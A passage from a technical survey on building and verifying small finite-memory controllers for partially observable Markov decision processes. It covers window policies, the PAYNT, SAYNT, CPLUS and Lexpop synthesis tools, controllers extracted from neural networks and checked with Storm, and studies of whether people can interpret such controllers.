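The summary is compact only compared with the full history. The planning time is a polynomial in the size of the problem times

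(C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ · log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

where A and O are the numbers of actions and observations, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that the theorem does not specify. With four actions, ten observations, ten states, 100 steps, ρ = 1/2 and ε = 1, setting all three constants to 1 makes this factor about 10⁴². The theorem explains why such worlds are easier than the general case, but it does not produce a controller that a model checker could handle.

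### Short windows and small controllers

Even a short window can need an enormous number of memory nodes. With 4 actions and 10 observations, there are 40¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, or about 10¹⁶. By comparison, the largest product chains described earlier had around two million states.

The ring task of Kutay and colleagues, again with 16 places and a beacon reading one time in ten, shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose the object moves at most one place at a time, so that there are 19 possible readings (16 places and three moves), and the agent keeps a window of readings alone. Once the first reading has dropped out, the window contains no beacon reading with probability 0.9ᴸ, and the agent's guess is then wrong 15 times in 16. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total loss is

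20 · (15/16) · (0.9 × 0.95)ᴸ

which shrinks geometrically with L, like Kara and Yüksel's first bound.

| Memory | Nodes | Loss (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Window, L = 1 | 1 | 16.03 |
| Window, L = 5 | 130,321 | 8.57 |
| Window, L = 10 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3.91 |
| Window, L = 20 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.82 |
| Controller that stores the place | 16 | 0 |

The windows are wasteful because they record every move separately, when only the sum matters.

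If the window also includes the agent's own guesses, L = 2 is enough, because the previous guess gives the object's previous position and adding the latest move gives the new one. The agent uses its past actions as memory. This works only when its actions can vary enough to carry the information, which they can't in a corridor where the agent can only walk forward.

In such a corridor, a single bit can store an early cue for the whole walk, but any fixed window loses it once the corridor is longer than the window.

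A designer can often shrink a window policy before checking it. The checker needs to build only the windows that can occur, and it can merge windows that lead to the same behaviour from then on. Kara and Yüksel suggest also discarding very unlikely windows to save computation when planning. This is risky for a safety requirement because the unlikely windows may be the ones that precede an accident. A cautious designer would count every run that enters a discarded window as a failure.

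Windows work well when new observations keep providing the information the agent needs, as in tracking a vehicle with a noisy radar, or when past events soon stop mattering, as in managing a queue that often empties. They work badly when the agent needs something it observed long ago, such as an instruction it received once or which rooms it has already searched. Remembering the instruction takes only a few nodes, but remembering the rooms may take many, since ten rooms searched in any order give 2¹⁰ possible sets of searched rooms.

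### Learning a window policy from data

All the bounds so far assume that the designer knows the world's probabilities when choosing the policy. The 2021 paper by Kara and Yüksel also proves that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, converges when it treats windows as states, but it does not establish how much data the method needs. Jordan and Kamgarpour showed how much data a different method needs in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (April 2026).

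The agent acts at random for one long run. A program counts how often one window follows another under each action and uses the frequencies as a model. It then computes the best action for every window in that model. The model may not match the real world exactly, because the next observation can depend on the whole history and not just on the window, but filter stability keeps this mismatch small.

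To guarantee stability, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that every state can follow every other in one step with probability at least p, and that every state produces every observation with probability at least q. Each step then multiplies the gap between beliefs by at most 1 − Spq. For a fixed window length L, the amount of data needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the estimated probabilities. This is the best possible rate for fully observed worlds, and it improves on the 1/ε⁴ implied by earlier results for windows. But ε cannot be smaller than 2(1 − Spq)ᴸ⁻¹, so greater accuracy also requires a longer window, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with L.

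The second assumption excludes perfect sensors, because they never show the wrong state. A window of length one would be optimal with such a sensor, so the assumption isn't necessary for a short memory to be enough. It is there partly to ensure that every window appears in the data.

The paper's test shows how cautious the guarantee is. A hidden state takes one of two values and switches with probability 0.05. The agent can probe the state, which reveals it with probability 0.95, or bet on one of the values. Here p is 0.05 and q is 0.025, so Spq is 0.0025. For a window of length five, the theorem requires more than 10²⁷ steps of data at 95 per cent confidence and still allows an error of 1.98 in each estimated probability, which is no guarantee. In the simulation, however, the learned policies approached the best value for each window length from one to five, and longer windows did better.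 A good policy probes once, bets on the result for several steps and then probes again.

The learned model is of limited use for checking safety because it predicts observations, not hidden states. A model checker could use it to estimate how often an alarm will sound, but would still need a model of the tank to calculate how often the tank overflows without setting off the alarm.

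## How are small verified controllers made in practice?

The theorems about short windows guarantee good policies only in favourable worlds, and usually with far more nodes than a model checker can handle. Engineers who need a small controller for a particular world use programs that may not find a good one, and then check the result. Some of these programs search among controllers, using the world model to rule out bad candidates. Others train a neural network to do the task and then extract a controller that imitates it.

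### Early search methods

Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier's bounded policy iteration (2003) fixes the number of nodes and improves one node at a time. It uses a linear program to look for new probabilities for the node's actions and the nodes that follow it that would raise the node's value in every world state. It stops when no node can be improved this way. In 2010 Christopher Amato, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein instead gave the polynomial equations for the whole controller to a general nonlinear solver, which can change all the nodes at once. Both methods can get stuck at a controller that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists.

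Other researchers wrote the search as an integer program, in which yes-or-no variables represent the entries of the controller's table. Such a program can in principle find the best controller, but the solver also has to compute each candidate's value, which model checkers do much faster.

### Ruling out many controllers at once

PAYNT, a synthesis tool built on the model checker Storm, separates these two jobs. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works for deterministic controllers. The designer first fixes the controller's shape, a table with a blank entry for each combination of node and observation. Each entry needs an action and a next node. Every way of filling in the table gives one controller and therefore one product chain, so the shape represents a family of chains.

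To avoid checking the chains one by one, PAYNT imagines an agent that can see the world state as well as its memory node. This agent can choose the best entry separately for each pair of state and node, so the program can find its best policy quickly. No controller in the family can do better, because the imaginary agent could always copy it. The agent's value is therefore an upper bound for the whole family, and there are three possible outcomes:

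- If the bound is below the required threshold, PAYNT discards the whole family.
- If the bound meets the threshold and the agent makes the same choice in all states that look alike, its choices fill in the table. PAYNT has found a controller that passes.
- If the bound meets the threshold but the agent's choices differ between states that look alike, PAYNT splits the family and examines each part.

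In the earlier example of two places that look alike, the agent must go left at the first and right at the second. With one node, the imaginary agent succeeds with probability 1, but only by using two different entries for the same observation. PAYNT therefore splits the family into "left" and "right". Each part has an upper bound of 0, so no deterministic one-node controller ever succeeds. Each part here contains only one controller, but in a larger task a single bound can eliminate billions.

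When several entries cause conflicts, PAYNT splits on the one that matters most, judged by how much changing it would affect the value and how often the agent uses it. A faster setting keeps only the options that the imaginary agent chose. This setting can discard the best controller, but without it the search found no good controllers for a set of drone tasks.

PAYNT can also use one failed candidate to rule out others. It looks for a small part of the candidate's chain that is enough to explain the failure. Whenever a run leaves this part, PAYNT assumes the best outcome that the upper bounds allow. If the success probability is still too low, every controller with the same entries in that part must fail too. Suppose a one-node controller has ten observations and four actions, and the failure depends on only three entries. PAYNT can then discard all 16,384 tables that share those entries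 after checking one of them.

*Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) describes splitting and counterexamples as complementary ways to divide up a family of candidates. Splitting starts with all the candidates and narrows them down, while the counterexample method starts with one and eliminates others like it. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, adding counterexamples to splitting usually made no difference. The exception was a 900-state grid, where the imaginary agent's problem was 15 times larger than a single candidate's chain. Splitting alone found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes, while the combination found a good one in 3 seconds.

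### Adding memory where it helps

If no controller of the current shape is good enough, PAYNT adds memory. It can add a memory node for a single observation instead of for all of them, which keeps the family of candidate controllers much smaller.

In one example, the agent starts at a random place in a maze and must reach the exit in as few steps as possible. With one node, the agent cannot be sure of getting out, because one observation requires "right" in some places and "left" in others. PAYNT adds a node for that observation, then finds a similar conflict between "up" and "down" at another observation and adds a node there too. In the third round, it finds a controller that takes 7.17 steps on average, and more memory would not improve that average.

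Adding a node also creates duplicates, because swapping the names of two nodes changes the table but not the behaviour. PAYNT removes these duplicates by restricting what each node may do. In the example with two places, it could forbid "right" at the first node and "left" at the second. The imaginary agent then has to switch nodes between the two places, and its choices immediately form a valid controller. This restriction is safe the first time, but repeated restrictions can exclude the best controller.

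Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their method with Storm's belief exploration, which calculates how the agent's belief can develop and chooses an action for each belief. The table shows results for five of their twelve models, with a time limit of about 30 minutes. Higher values are better for the first three models, and lower values are better for the last two.

| Model | Belief exploration | PAYNT's method, first result | PAYNT's method, best result |
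|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles | 0.85 in 1,913 s | 0.85 in under 1 s | 0.92 in 874 s |
| Drone | 0.92 in 1,902 s | 0.93 in 3 s | 0.97 in 611 s |
| Refuelling | 0.67 in under 1 s | 0.63 in 3 s | 0.67 in 170 s |
| Hallway (steps) | 19.2 in under 1 s | 16.3 in under 1 s | 14.9 in 156 s |
| Rocks (cost) | 20 in 230 s | 42 in 3 s | 42 in 3 s |

The drone controller with value 0.93 needed no memory, and the one with value 0.97 had two added nodes. On a slightly different version of the hallway model, an integer program had taken 3,345 seconds and 14 extra nodes to reach about 15.1 steps. The rocks task has 1,645 observations, so even a one-node table has 1,645 entries. The search on that task found nothing better than its first result.

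*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that checks tables before they are complete. A logic solver fills in one entry at a time, while a model checker computes the bound for all the tables that could still result. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Suppose the solver has chosen north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. The bound shows that the agent can no longer be certain of reaching its target, whatever it does on green. The choice for red is irrelevant because the agent never reaches a red tile, so the solver rules out every table that combines north on yellow with west on blue.

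Within half an hour, the new tool solved 88 of 106 tasks and PAYNT solved 86. The tasks included finding controllers and other kinds of Markov chain. PAYNT was the only tool to solve eight of them, and the new tool was the only one to solve five, so having both is useful.

### Combining controllers with belief exploration

Belief exploration has to stop because the number of possible beliefs is usually infinite. At each belief where it stops, Storm needs a policy with a known value to follow from then on. If that policy is bad, exploring more beliefs may not help. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on randomly generated grids where a robot had to avoid holes. Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs per grid size, but the policies it found had a guaranteed safety probability of 0 because it had no safe policy to use at the edge of the explored region.

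SAYNT, a 2023 tool from the groups behind PAYNT and Storm, uses small controllers at this edge. Once PAYNT has found a controller, the program knows its value V(s, n) for every world state s and memory node n. If the agent has belief b and starts the controller at node n, the expected value is

Σₛ b(s) · V(s, n)

For example, if a belief assigns equal probability to two states, and the controller succeeds from them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, it succeeds from that belief with probability 0.8. Storm can use this figure in place of a weaker one. PAYNT can use the policy found by belief exploration to identify promising actions and try controllers with those actions first. The two methods alternate, and each can improve the other's results.

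Hudák and colleagues note that the resulting policy often has a complicated structure. It may follow the explored beliefs at first and then switch to a controller. The policy is still finite, so a model checker can evaluate it, but it is no longer one small table.

### Learning a controller from a planner's answers

PAYNT is fast when a few nodes are enough, but the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of nodes. In May 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues published CPLUS, a method that builds a controller from a planner's answers instead of searching through tables. The planner, DESPOT, chooses the next action for a given history by simulating a sample of possible futures. It often chooses well, but it gives no guarantee and must simulate again at every step.

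CPLUS adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite-state machine from questions about its behaviour. It works as follows:

1. CPLUS records which actions DESPOT chooses after various sequences of observations.
2. It groups together sequences that lead to the same choices in every test so far. Each group becomes a memory node.
3. Storm checks the resulting controller, and CPLUS stops if it passes.
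4. If the controller fails, Storm lists runs that end badly until their total probability is too high for the specification. CPLUS looks along these runs for a point where DESPOT would have acted differently. It then adds a test that separates the histories it had wrongly grouped together, and builds a new controller.

If DESPOT agrees with the controller all along these runs, CPLUS reports failure, because following DESPOT would not be safe enough either.

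In the grid of twelve cells described earlier, suppose the robot must stay safe for ever with probability above 0.7. CPLUS starts with only one of DESPOT's choices, going right from the starting colour, so its first controller always goes right. Storm calculates that the first four moves all succeed, taking the robot off the grid, with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. CPLUS compares this run with DESPOT's choices and learns that the robot should turn after three moves. The next controller is the four-node one that stays safe with probability 0.729, so it passes.

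Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS always finds a controller if DESPOT's choices follow some finite-memory policy that is safe enough. CPLUS may stop earlier with a different controller that also passes verification.

Each tool had ten minutes per task. In the table, "with Storm" means that most answers came from a policy produced by Storm's belief exploration instead of from DESPOT.

| Task | World states | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT |
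|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 16 | 25 nodes, 78 s | 24 nodes, 49 s | 5 nodes, 1.4 s |
| Long hallway | 154 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | none found |
| Missing card, deck of 4 | 165 | 48 nodes, 12 s | 29 nodes, 7 s | 2 nodes, 0.2 s |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 306 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | none found |
| Duplicate card, deck of 4 | 197 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | none found |
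| Duplicate card, deck of 5 | 356 | none found | none found | none found |

In the long hallway, the robot must go right 50 times and then down. The rule is simple, but the controller needs many nodes to count the steps. In the card games, the agent draws cards at random and has to guess which card is missing or duplicated.

CPLUS can find controllers that are too large for PAYNT to find, but its controllers are often larger than necessary. In the first hallway it used 25 nodes where five were enough. On the randomly generated grids, where one node was usually enough, PAYNT solved 39 of 40 tasks and CPLUS solved 28. CPLUS also slows down when there are many possible observations, because it has to query each one.

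### Extracting a controller from a neural network

A recurrent neural network can learn from simulated runs in worlds too large for these search methods. Its memory is too large to check exactly, so the designer has to replace the network with a controller that behaves similarly.

Carr and colleagues use a loop of training, extraction, checking and retraining. A program first solves an easier version of the task in which the agent can see the state. It then runs the resulting policy in simulation and records what the agent would have observed and the actions it took. A network then learns to predict the actions from the observations alone.

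To extract a controller, the program adds a bottleneck that compresses the network's memory into a few numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. With B numbers there are at most 3ᴮ combinations, and each combination that occurs in simulation becomes a memory node. The program records in a table how the network moves between these nodes and which actions it chooses.

A model checker then tests the controller. If it fails, the checker identifies critical pairs of world state and memory node, from which the agent is too likely to fail. The program measures how random the controller's choices are at these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

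- If the average is above 0.5, the network is probably guessing because it has seen too few similar situations. The program generates more training runs that start from the critical states, after adjusting the recorded policy to do better in the worst of the states that look alike.
- If the average is 0.5 or lower, the choices are definite but wrong, which suggests that the controller has merged situations that the network can tell apart. The program therefore allows more memory.

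In the earlier example with three places that look alike, the one-node controller's choices are deterministic, so the program adds a node.

For each task, Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of this loop. On a 4 × 4 grid with a moving obstacle, the extracted controller reached its goal safely with probability 0.92, compared with 0.93 for an established solver. Extraction took 160 seconds, compared with 1,035 for the solver. On the 5 × 5 grid, the solver ran out of memory, while extraction produced a controller with a success probability of 0.95. The largest grid that extraction could handle was 30 × 30, with about four million states. Extraction took 17 hours on this grid and produced a controller with a success probability of 0.97. The network for this task learned from runs on a 10 × 10 grid, which was possible because the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

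The method did worse when the agent had to look for information. In one task, a rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks and can use a sensor to find out which rocks are good. The recorded policy came from an agent that could already see which rocks were good. It never used the sensor, so the network had no examples of sensor use to learn from. Carr and colleagues had to make the agent check nearby rocks from time to time. Even so, the controller earned 15.0 on a medium-sized version of the task, compared with 19.2 for a standard solver.

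### Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues avoid this problem with a system called Lexpop, which trains a network by trial and error without showing it the hidden state. Training therefore favors gathering information whenever doing so leads to a higher reward. The system works in three steps.

**Training.** The recurrent network learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Storm converts the world model into tables, which a fast simulator uses to run 256 copies of the task in parallel. Training takes about 23 minutes on a laptop processor.

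The trained network performs the task for about a million more steps while a program records its observations and actions. Hudák and colleagues compare two ways to extract a controller from these records.

One method uses Alergia, an existing algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the network's recorded runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs differ, so each point in the tree represents a history. Alergia merges two points if a statistical test finds no difference in the network's behaviour after their histories. The remaining points become the controller's memory nodes. If the network's policy is equivalent to a controller of this kind, Alergia recovers that controller given enough data, but the designer cannot easily control how many nodes it has.

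The other method, called SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network can store only which of a fixed number of memory nodes it is in. The difficulty is that neural networks learn through small adjustments, and a choice between nodes changes abruptly. During training, the network therefore uses a blend of nodes, such as 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of another:

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

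Here p contains a score for each node, g is random noise, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ falls during training, which brings the blend closer to a single node. After training, the program sets the memory to each node in turn, feeds in each possible observation, and records the probabilities of the next action and the next node in the controller's table.

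Hudák and colleagues found that the second network learned much more slowly when they trained it on the task directly, without the first, because its restricted memory made exploration harder. Learning with plenty of memory and reducing it afterwards worked better.

**Checking.** Storm builds the product chain and calculates the controller's value.

The table shows results for seven tasks. Lexpop ran ten times on each, and its figures are averages over the middle half of the runs. SAYNT had 30 minutes per task. Higher values are better on every task, and negative values represent costs. The numbers in brackets are average node counts, and SIG always used three nodes.

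| Task | World states | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
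| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Limiting the network to three nodes lowered the success probability only slightly. On evade-n17, it fell from an estimated 0.85 to an exact 0.84, still well above SAYNT's 0.58. On drone-2-8-1, it fell from 0.61 to 0.58, against 0.40 for SAYNT. SAYNT did poorly on the largest tasks because it had too many beliefs to explore and hardly improved on the memoryless policy it started with.

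SAYNT clearly outperformed the SIG controller on rocks-16, with −36.91 against −48.70. The memory limit explains very little of this difference, since the network itself reached only −48.17. Hudák and colleagues attribute SAYNT's advantage to its full use of the model, which is still practical at this size. On maze-10, the difference between SAYNT and the extracted controllers was not statistically significant.

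SIG did better than Alergia on rocks-16 and the two network tasks, and about equally well on most of the others. Its controllers were also smaller, and Alergia's took up to six times as long to check. But small controllers may not always be enough, because extraction sometimes lost much more of the network's performance when Hudák and colleagues trained Lexpop for whole sets of possible models.

### The guarantee belongs to the controller

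Storm's result applies to the extracted controller, not to the network. Carr and colleagues check every controller they extract, so their controllers have formal guarantees. Chakraborty and colleagues describe extraction from neural networks as giving no formal guarantees, but in Carr and colleagues' work that is true only of the network.

Verifying the controller is a weak basis for a guarantee about the network, even when the controller closely imitates it. This matters because a designer might prefer to deploy the network, which often scores slightly higher. Suppose that after any history, the two choose the same action 99.9 per cent of the time. In a run of 600 steps, they would differ at least once with probability 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. After the first difference, the check on the controller no longer limits what the network might do. In practice, engineers also measure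 agreement on recorded runs, which may not include the rare situations that lead to accidents.

The designer therefore has to deploy the controller itself. The cost is the small loss of value in extraction, such as 0.01 on evade-n17.

### The search does not have to be trustworthy

The check is valid however the controller was found, which matters because the search methods take many shortcuts. PAYNT may discard good candidates to save time. In the experiments with CPLUS, DESPOT used a discount factor of 0.95 and so gave little weight to accidents in the distant future. Lexpop's network also learned with a discount factor, although the real tasks had none. In tasks where the agent had to reach a target, it received an artificial reward of 40 for reaching it. When the network chose an action that was not allowed, the simulator replaced it with a random one, and the network received no signal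 that this had happened.

Any of these shortcuts could produce a bad controller, but none of them makes Storm's calculation of how good the controller is less accurate. The designer has to trust the world model, the specification, the model checker and the software that runs the table. A second model checker, such as PRISM, can repeat the calculation.

Exact checking also makes it safe to try many candidates. If a designer estimates the values of ten controllers by simulation and picks the highest, the winner's estimate tends to be too high, because the choice favours lucky results. Exact values have no sampling error, so the designer can run Lexpop ten times, or run it alongside PAYNT and CPLUS, and keep the best controller without correcting for the number of attempts.

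A failed search is much less informative, because a suitable controller may still exist even if extraction or CPLUS finds nothing good enough. PAYNT can prove that no deterministic controller of a given shape meets the specification, but only if it runs without shortcuts and eliminates the entire family of such controllers. In that case the designer has to trust the search, because there is no controller to check.

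## Are small controllers easier for people to understand?

A model checker can calculate how often a controller fails, but an engineer repairing it also needs to know why it acts as it does. A graph with three nodes looks much easier to read than a network with thousands of weights. Many researchers have relied on that impression, but few have tested it on people.

### State machines from game-playing networks

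The best-known evidence that small controllers are easier to understand comes from six Atari games. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) suspected that a recurrent network's many memory values often store only a few distinct facts. They looked for those facts by turning trained networks into state machines.

Koul and colleagues first let a trained network play and recorded its memory and its internal summary of each image. They then trained a *quantised bottleneck* for each, which compresses its input into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, as in Carr and colleagues' extraction loop. They inserted both bottlenecks into the original network, so that its memory and everything it saw had to pass through them. If the network then played worse, they trained it further to match its original action probabilities.

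Running the modified network then produced a table that gives the next memory state for each current state and each class of images. A class is one combination of unit values. Finally, a standard algorithm minimised the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes afterwards. It also merged image classes that always have the same effect.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 trials. For each Atari game, the table shows the result from the best-scoring of four bottleneck sizes, with ties broken in favor of the machine with the fewest states.

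| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Image classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The tables show how each policy uses its memory. In Pong, the next state depends only on the image class, so the policy ignores its memory. The machine has three states, one per action, only because it is in Moore form. In Mealy form, it would be a controller with one node.

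The Bowling and Freeway machines have a single image class, so they respond to every image in the same way. In Freeway the policy always moves up. In Bowling it makes a fixed series of moves and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play. The other three policies use both memory and images.

The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the bottlenecks reproduced badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never presses it.

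These machines show in broad terms what a policy uses, but less about how it plays, because a neural network still sorts the images into classes and a label such as "class 7" means nothing to a reader. Koul and colleagues did not try to work out what the states and classes stood for in any of the games.

### The smallest machine is not always the clearest

Two of the same researchers later tried to find those meanings and concluded that minimising was part of what made them hard to find. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) point out that the algorithm preserves a machine's actions but ignores what its states mean. In one minimised Pong machine, four scenes that look quite different to a person all lead to the same state.

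They therefore kept the large machine and simplified only the drawing. A series of states with no branches becomes a single arrow, and several arrows between the same two states become one. Most of the remaining states are *decision points*, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

One Pong machine with several hundred states had a single decision point, which it reached once per round. It then entered one of three loops, each of which won the point. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. When Danesh and colleagues removed two of the loops, the machine still scored 21. A tool that highlights the important parts of an image had picked out the ball and the paddles, so a viewer might easily have concluded that the policy was tracking the ball.

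They repeated this test at every decision point in seven Atari games, removing branches one at a time as long as the score held up. In all seven, they could remove every decision point. The Space Invaders policy went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820.

In Pong, the minimised machine suggests a policy that reacts to images without needing memory, but the pruned machine plays a fixed sequence of actions and doesn't need the images. Both descriptions can work because the games were deterministic. If every game unfolds the same way, each image also shows how far the game has got, so an agent can either react to the image or count steps.

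Pruning also produced clearer machines in tasks with random starting positions. In one, a motor has to swing up a hanging arm with two links. The minimised machine has three states, and Danesh and colleagues could not clearly describe how it works. The pruned machine has four states but is easy to describe. It pushes the lower link one way until the link stops rising, then pushes it the other way.

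However, unlike minimising, pruning changes the policy. In the arm task, pruning lowered the average score slightly, from −77.1 to −80.7. A designer who wants to use a pruned machine has to verify it separately, and an explanation of the pruned machine may not be true of the original.

Some policies remain complicated. In a simulated moon landing, pruning only reduced one machine from 195 decision points to 184. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions but not the whole policy. When they made Atari games random, the machines mostly became large collections of unrelated sequences.

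### Few nodes, large tables

A controller with very few nodes can still be unreadable. One example is Lexpop's three-node controller for the pursuit task with 158,000 possible observations. A drawing of the three nodes doesn't show which action the controller takes for each observation or why it moves between nodes.

In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) replace these tables with decision trees. Each node gets one tree for choosing actions and another for updating the memory. A program builds each tree by finding the yes-or-no question that best separates table rows with different outputs, then repeating this within each group until all its rows have the same output. The trees reproduce the tables exactly, so the controller's behaviour and value stay the same.

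Their example is a maze with a corridor along the top and three passages leading down from its left end, centre and right end. The cheese is at the bottom of the central passage. A mouse starts at a random place in the passages and can sense only which directions are open, so it cannot tell the passages apart, or the two stretches of corridor between them.

A controller with two nodes solves the maze:

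- At the first node, the mouse goes up its passage and then left along the corridor, until it reaches the left end or the centre.
- At the second node, it goes right until it reaches the centre, then down to the cheese.

In the original tables, each observation is a row of seven zeros and ones. The first node's action tree needs only two tests. If the mouse can go left, it does. Otherwise, if it can go down, it must be in a passage, so it goes up. If it can do neither, it has not yet entered the maze. None of the trees checks whether the mouse can go up, so a reader can tell that this information is irrelevant.

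Even this small example contains a mistake that is easy to miss. According to the text, the mouse should stay at the first node while it is in a passage. But the published memory table and tree both move it to the second node as soon as it sees a passage, where it would go down, so a mouse that started in either outer passage would never reach the cheese. A reader can find the mistake by following the tree step by step, but a model checker would find it immediately.

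Azeem and colleagues compared the number of rows in each table with the number of nodes in the corresponding tree. On tasks where the agent must reach its goal with probability 1, the trees were on average 13.5 times smaller for memory updates and 1.7 times smaller for actions. On a second set of tasks, where the agent optimises a probability or reward, they were 5.54 and 1.66 times smaller. Memory updates shrink more because they can depend on both the current observation and the next one, which makes their tables much longer. Building the trees for the whole first set took less than six minutes, while finding the policies took 94.

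In the longer version of their paper, Azeem and colleagues also ask whether the trees lead to real understanding. In one example, a rover must cross a slippery 6 × 6 grid without running out of fuel. Its controller's tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for memory updates. The trees show that the rover goes south, then east, then north to the wall and west to the wall. This returns it to its starting corner to refuel, but a person still has to recognise that the route is a loop.

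The benefit of going in circles is harder to see. The rover sometimes slips and moves two squares instead of one. If it slips on both of its first two moves, it lands on a second fuel station, from which it can reach the goal. The controller repeats the circuit until this happens. This explanation depends on the map and on how the rover moves, which are not in the trees.

A controller that recommends tests and treatments for heart disease was even harder to understand. In some situations it chooses at random, for instance an invasive procedure with probability 0.57 and medicine with probability 0.43. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are difficult to interpret and suggest combining them with a doctor's judgement.

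### Learning smaller controllers from large policies

Trees make each node easier to read but don't reduce the number of nodes. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reduce that number in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*. They start from a policy that Storm found by belief exploration, and this policy may distinguish thousands of beliefs. Like CPLUS, their program adapts the L* algorithm, but it continues until the controller matches the whole policy.

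Bork and colleagues tried three ways of filling the gaps where Storm stops exploring and falls back on a simple policy. The first keeps Storm's fallback policies. The second chooses at random among the actions that the controller takes elsewhere after the same observation. The third allows any action that helps merge nodes. The table gives the value of each resulting controller, with its size in brackets. Higher values are better except in the last row, where the values are costs.

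| Task | Storm's policy | Fallback kept | Random choice | Smallest controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.05 (4,517) | 0.05 (16) | 0.16 (17) | 0.06 (12) |
| Refuelling | 0.14 (46) | 0.14 (4) | 0.23 (4) | 0.23 (3) |
| Grid with holes | 0.80 (10) | 0.80 (5) | 0.93 (6) | 0.71 (3) |
| Database queries | 395.7 (43) | 395.7 (9) | 391.9 (9) | 343.9 (4) |
| Artificial test | 3,009 (64) | 3,009 (61) | 98 (62) | 98 (1) |

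More than 80 per cent of the controllers had fewer than ten nodes. Some outperformed the original policy, because a rule learned from the explored part worked better in the unexplored parts than Storm's fallback. But the smallest controller was sometimes clearly worse, as in the grid with holes.

That grid also shows why the number of nodes is a poor measure of clarity. PAYNT found a three-node controller that moves right once and then alternates between right and down. Storm's policy moves right three times and then always down, which takes at least five nodes because the controller has to count its moves. Storm's rule is at least as easy to explain, although PAYNT's controller is more successful.

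Bork and colleagues argue that their controllers are easier to understand because they are smaller. Azeem and colleagues say that they use size as a stand-in for ease of understanding. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes running time and memory use as other substitutes, because experiments with people are expensive. It also cites an argument that a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these measures tracks human understanding.

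### Experiments with people

The most informative experiment concerns specifications rather than controllers. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of the LTL used in model checking, and participants saw them as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. For each set of rules, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey it.

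Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. The length and complexity of the rules made no significant difference either, but all of the rules were fairly short.

Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did better on average, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

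To judge a controller's safety by reading it, a person would have to consider every possible run, not just a typical one. Exact verification does this reliably, but the participants in this experiment, who also had to consider every run, did it badly even with decision trees.

Other experiments ask people to predict single actions. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network, each of which balanced a pole on a cart. Participants had to work out what each policy would do in five situations. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and measured their accuracy, speed and trust over four trials.

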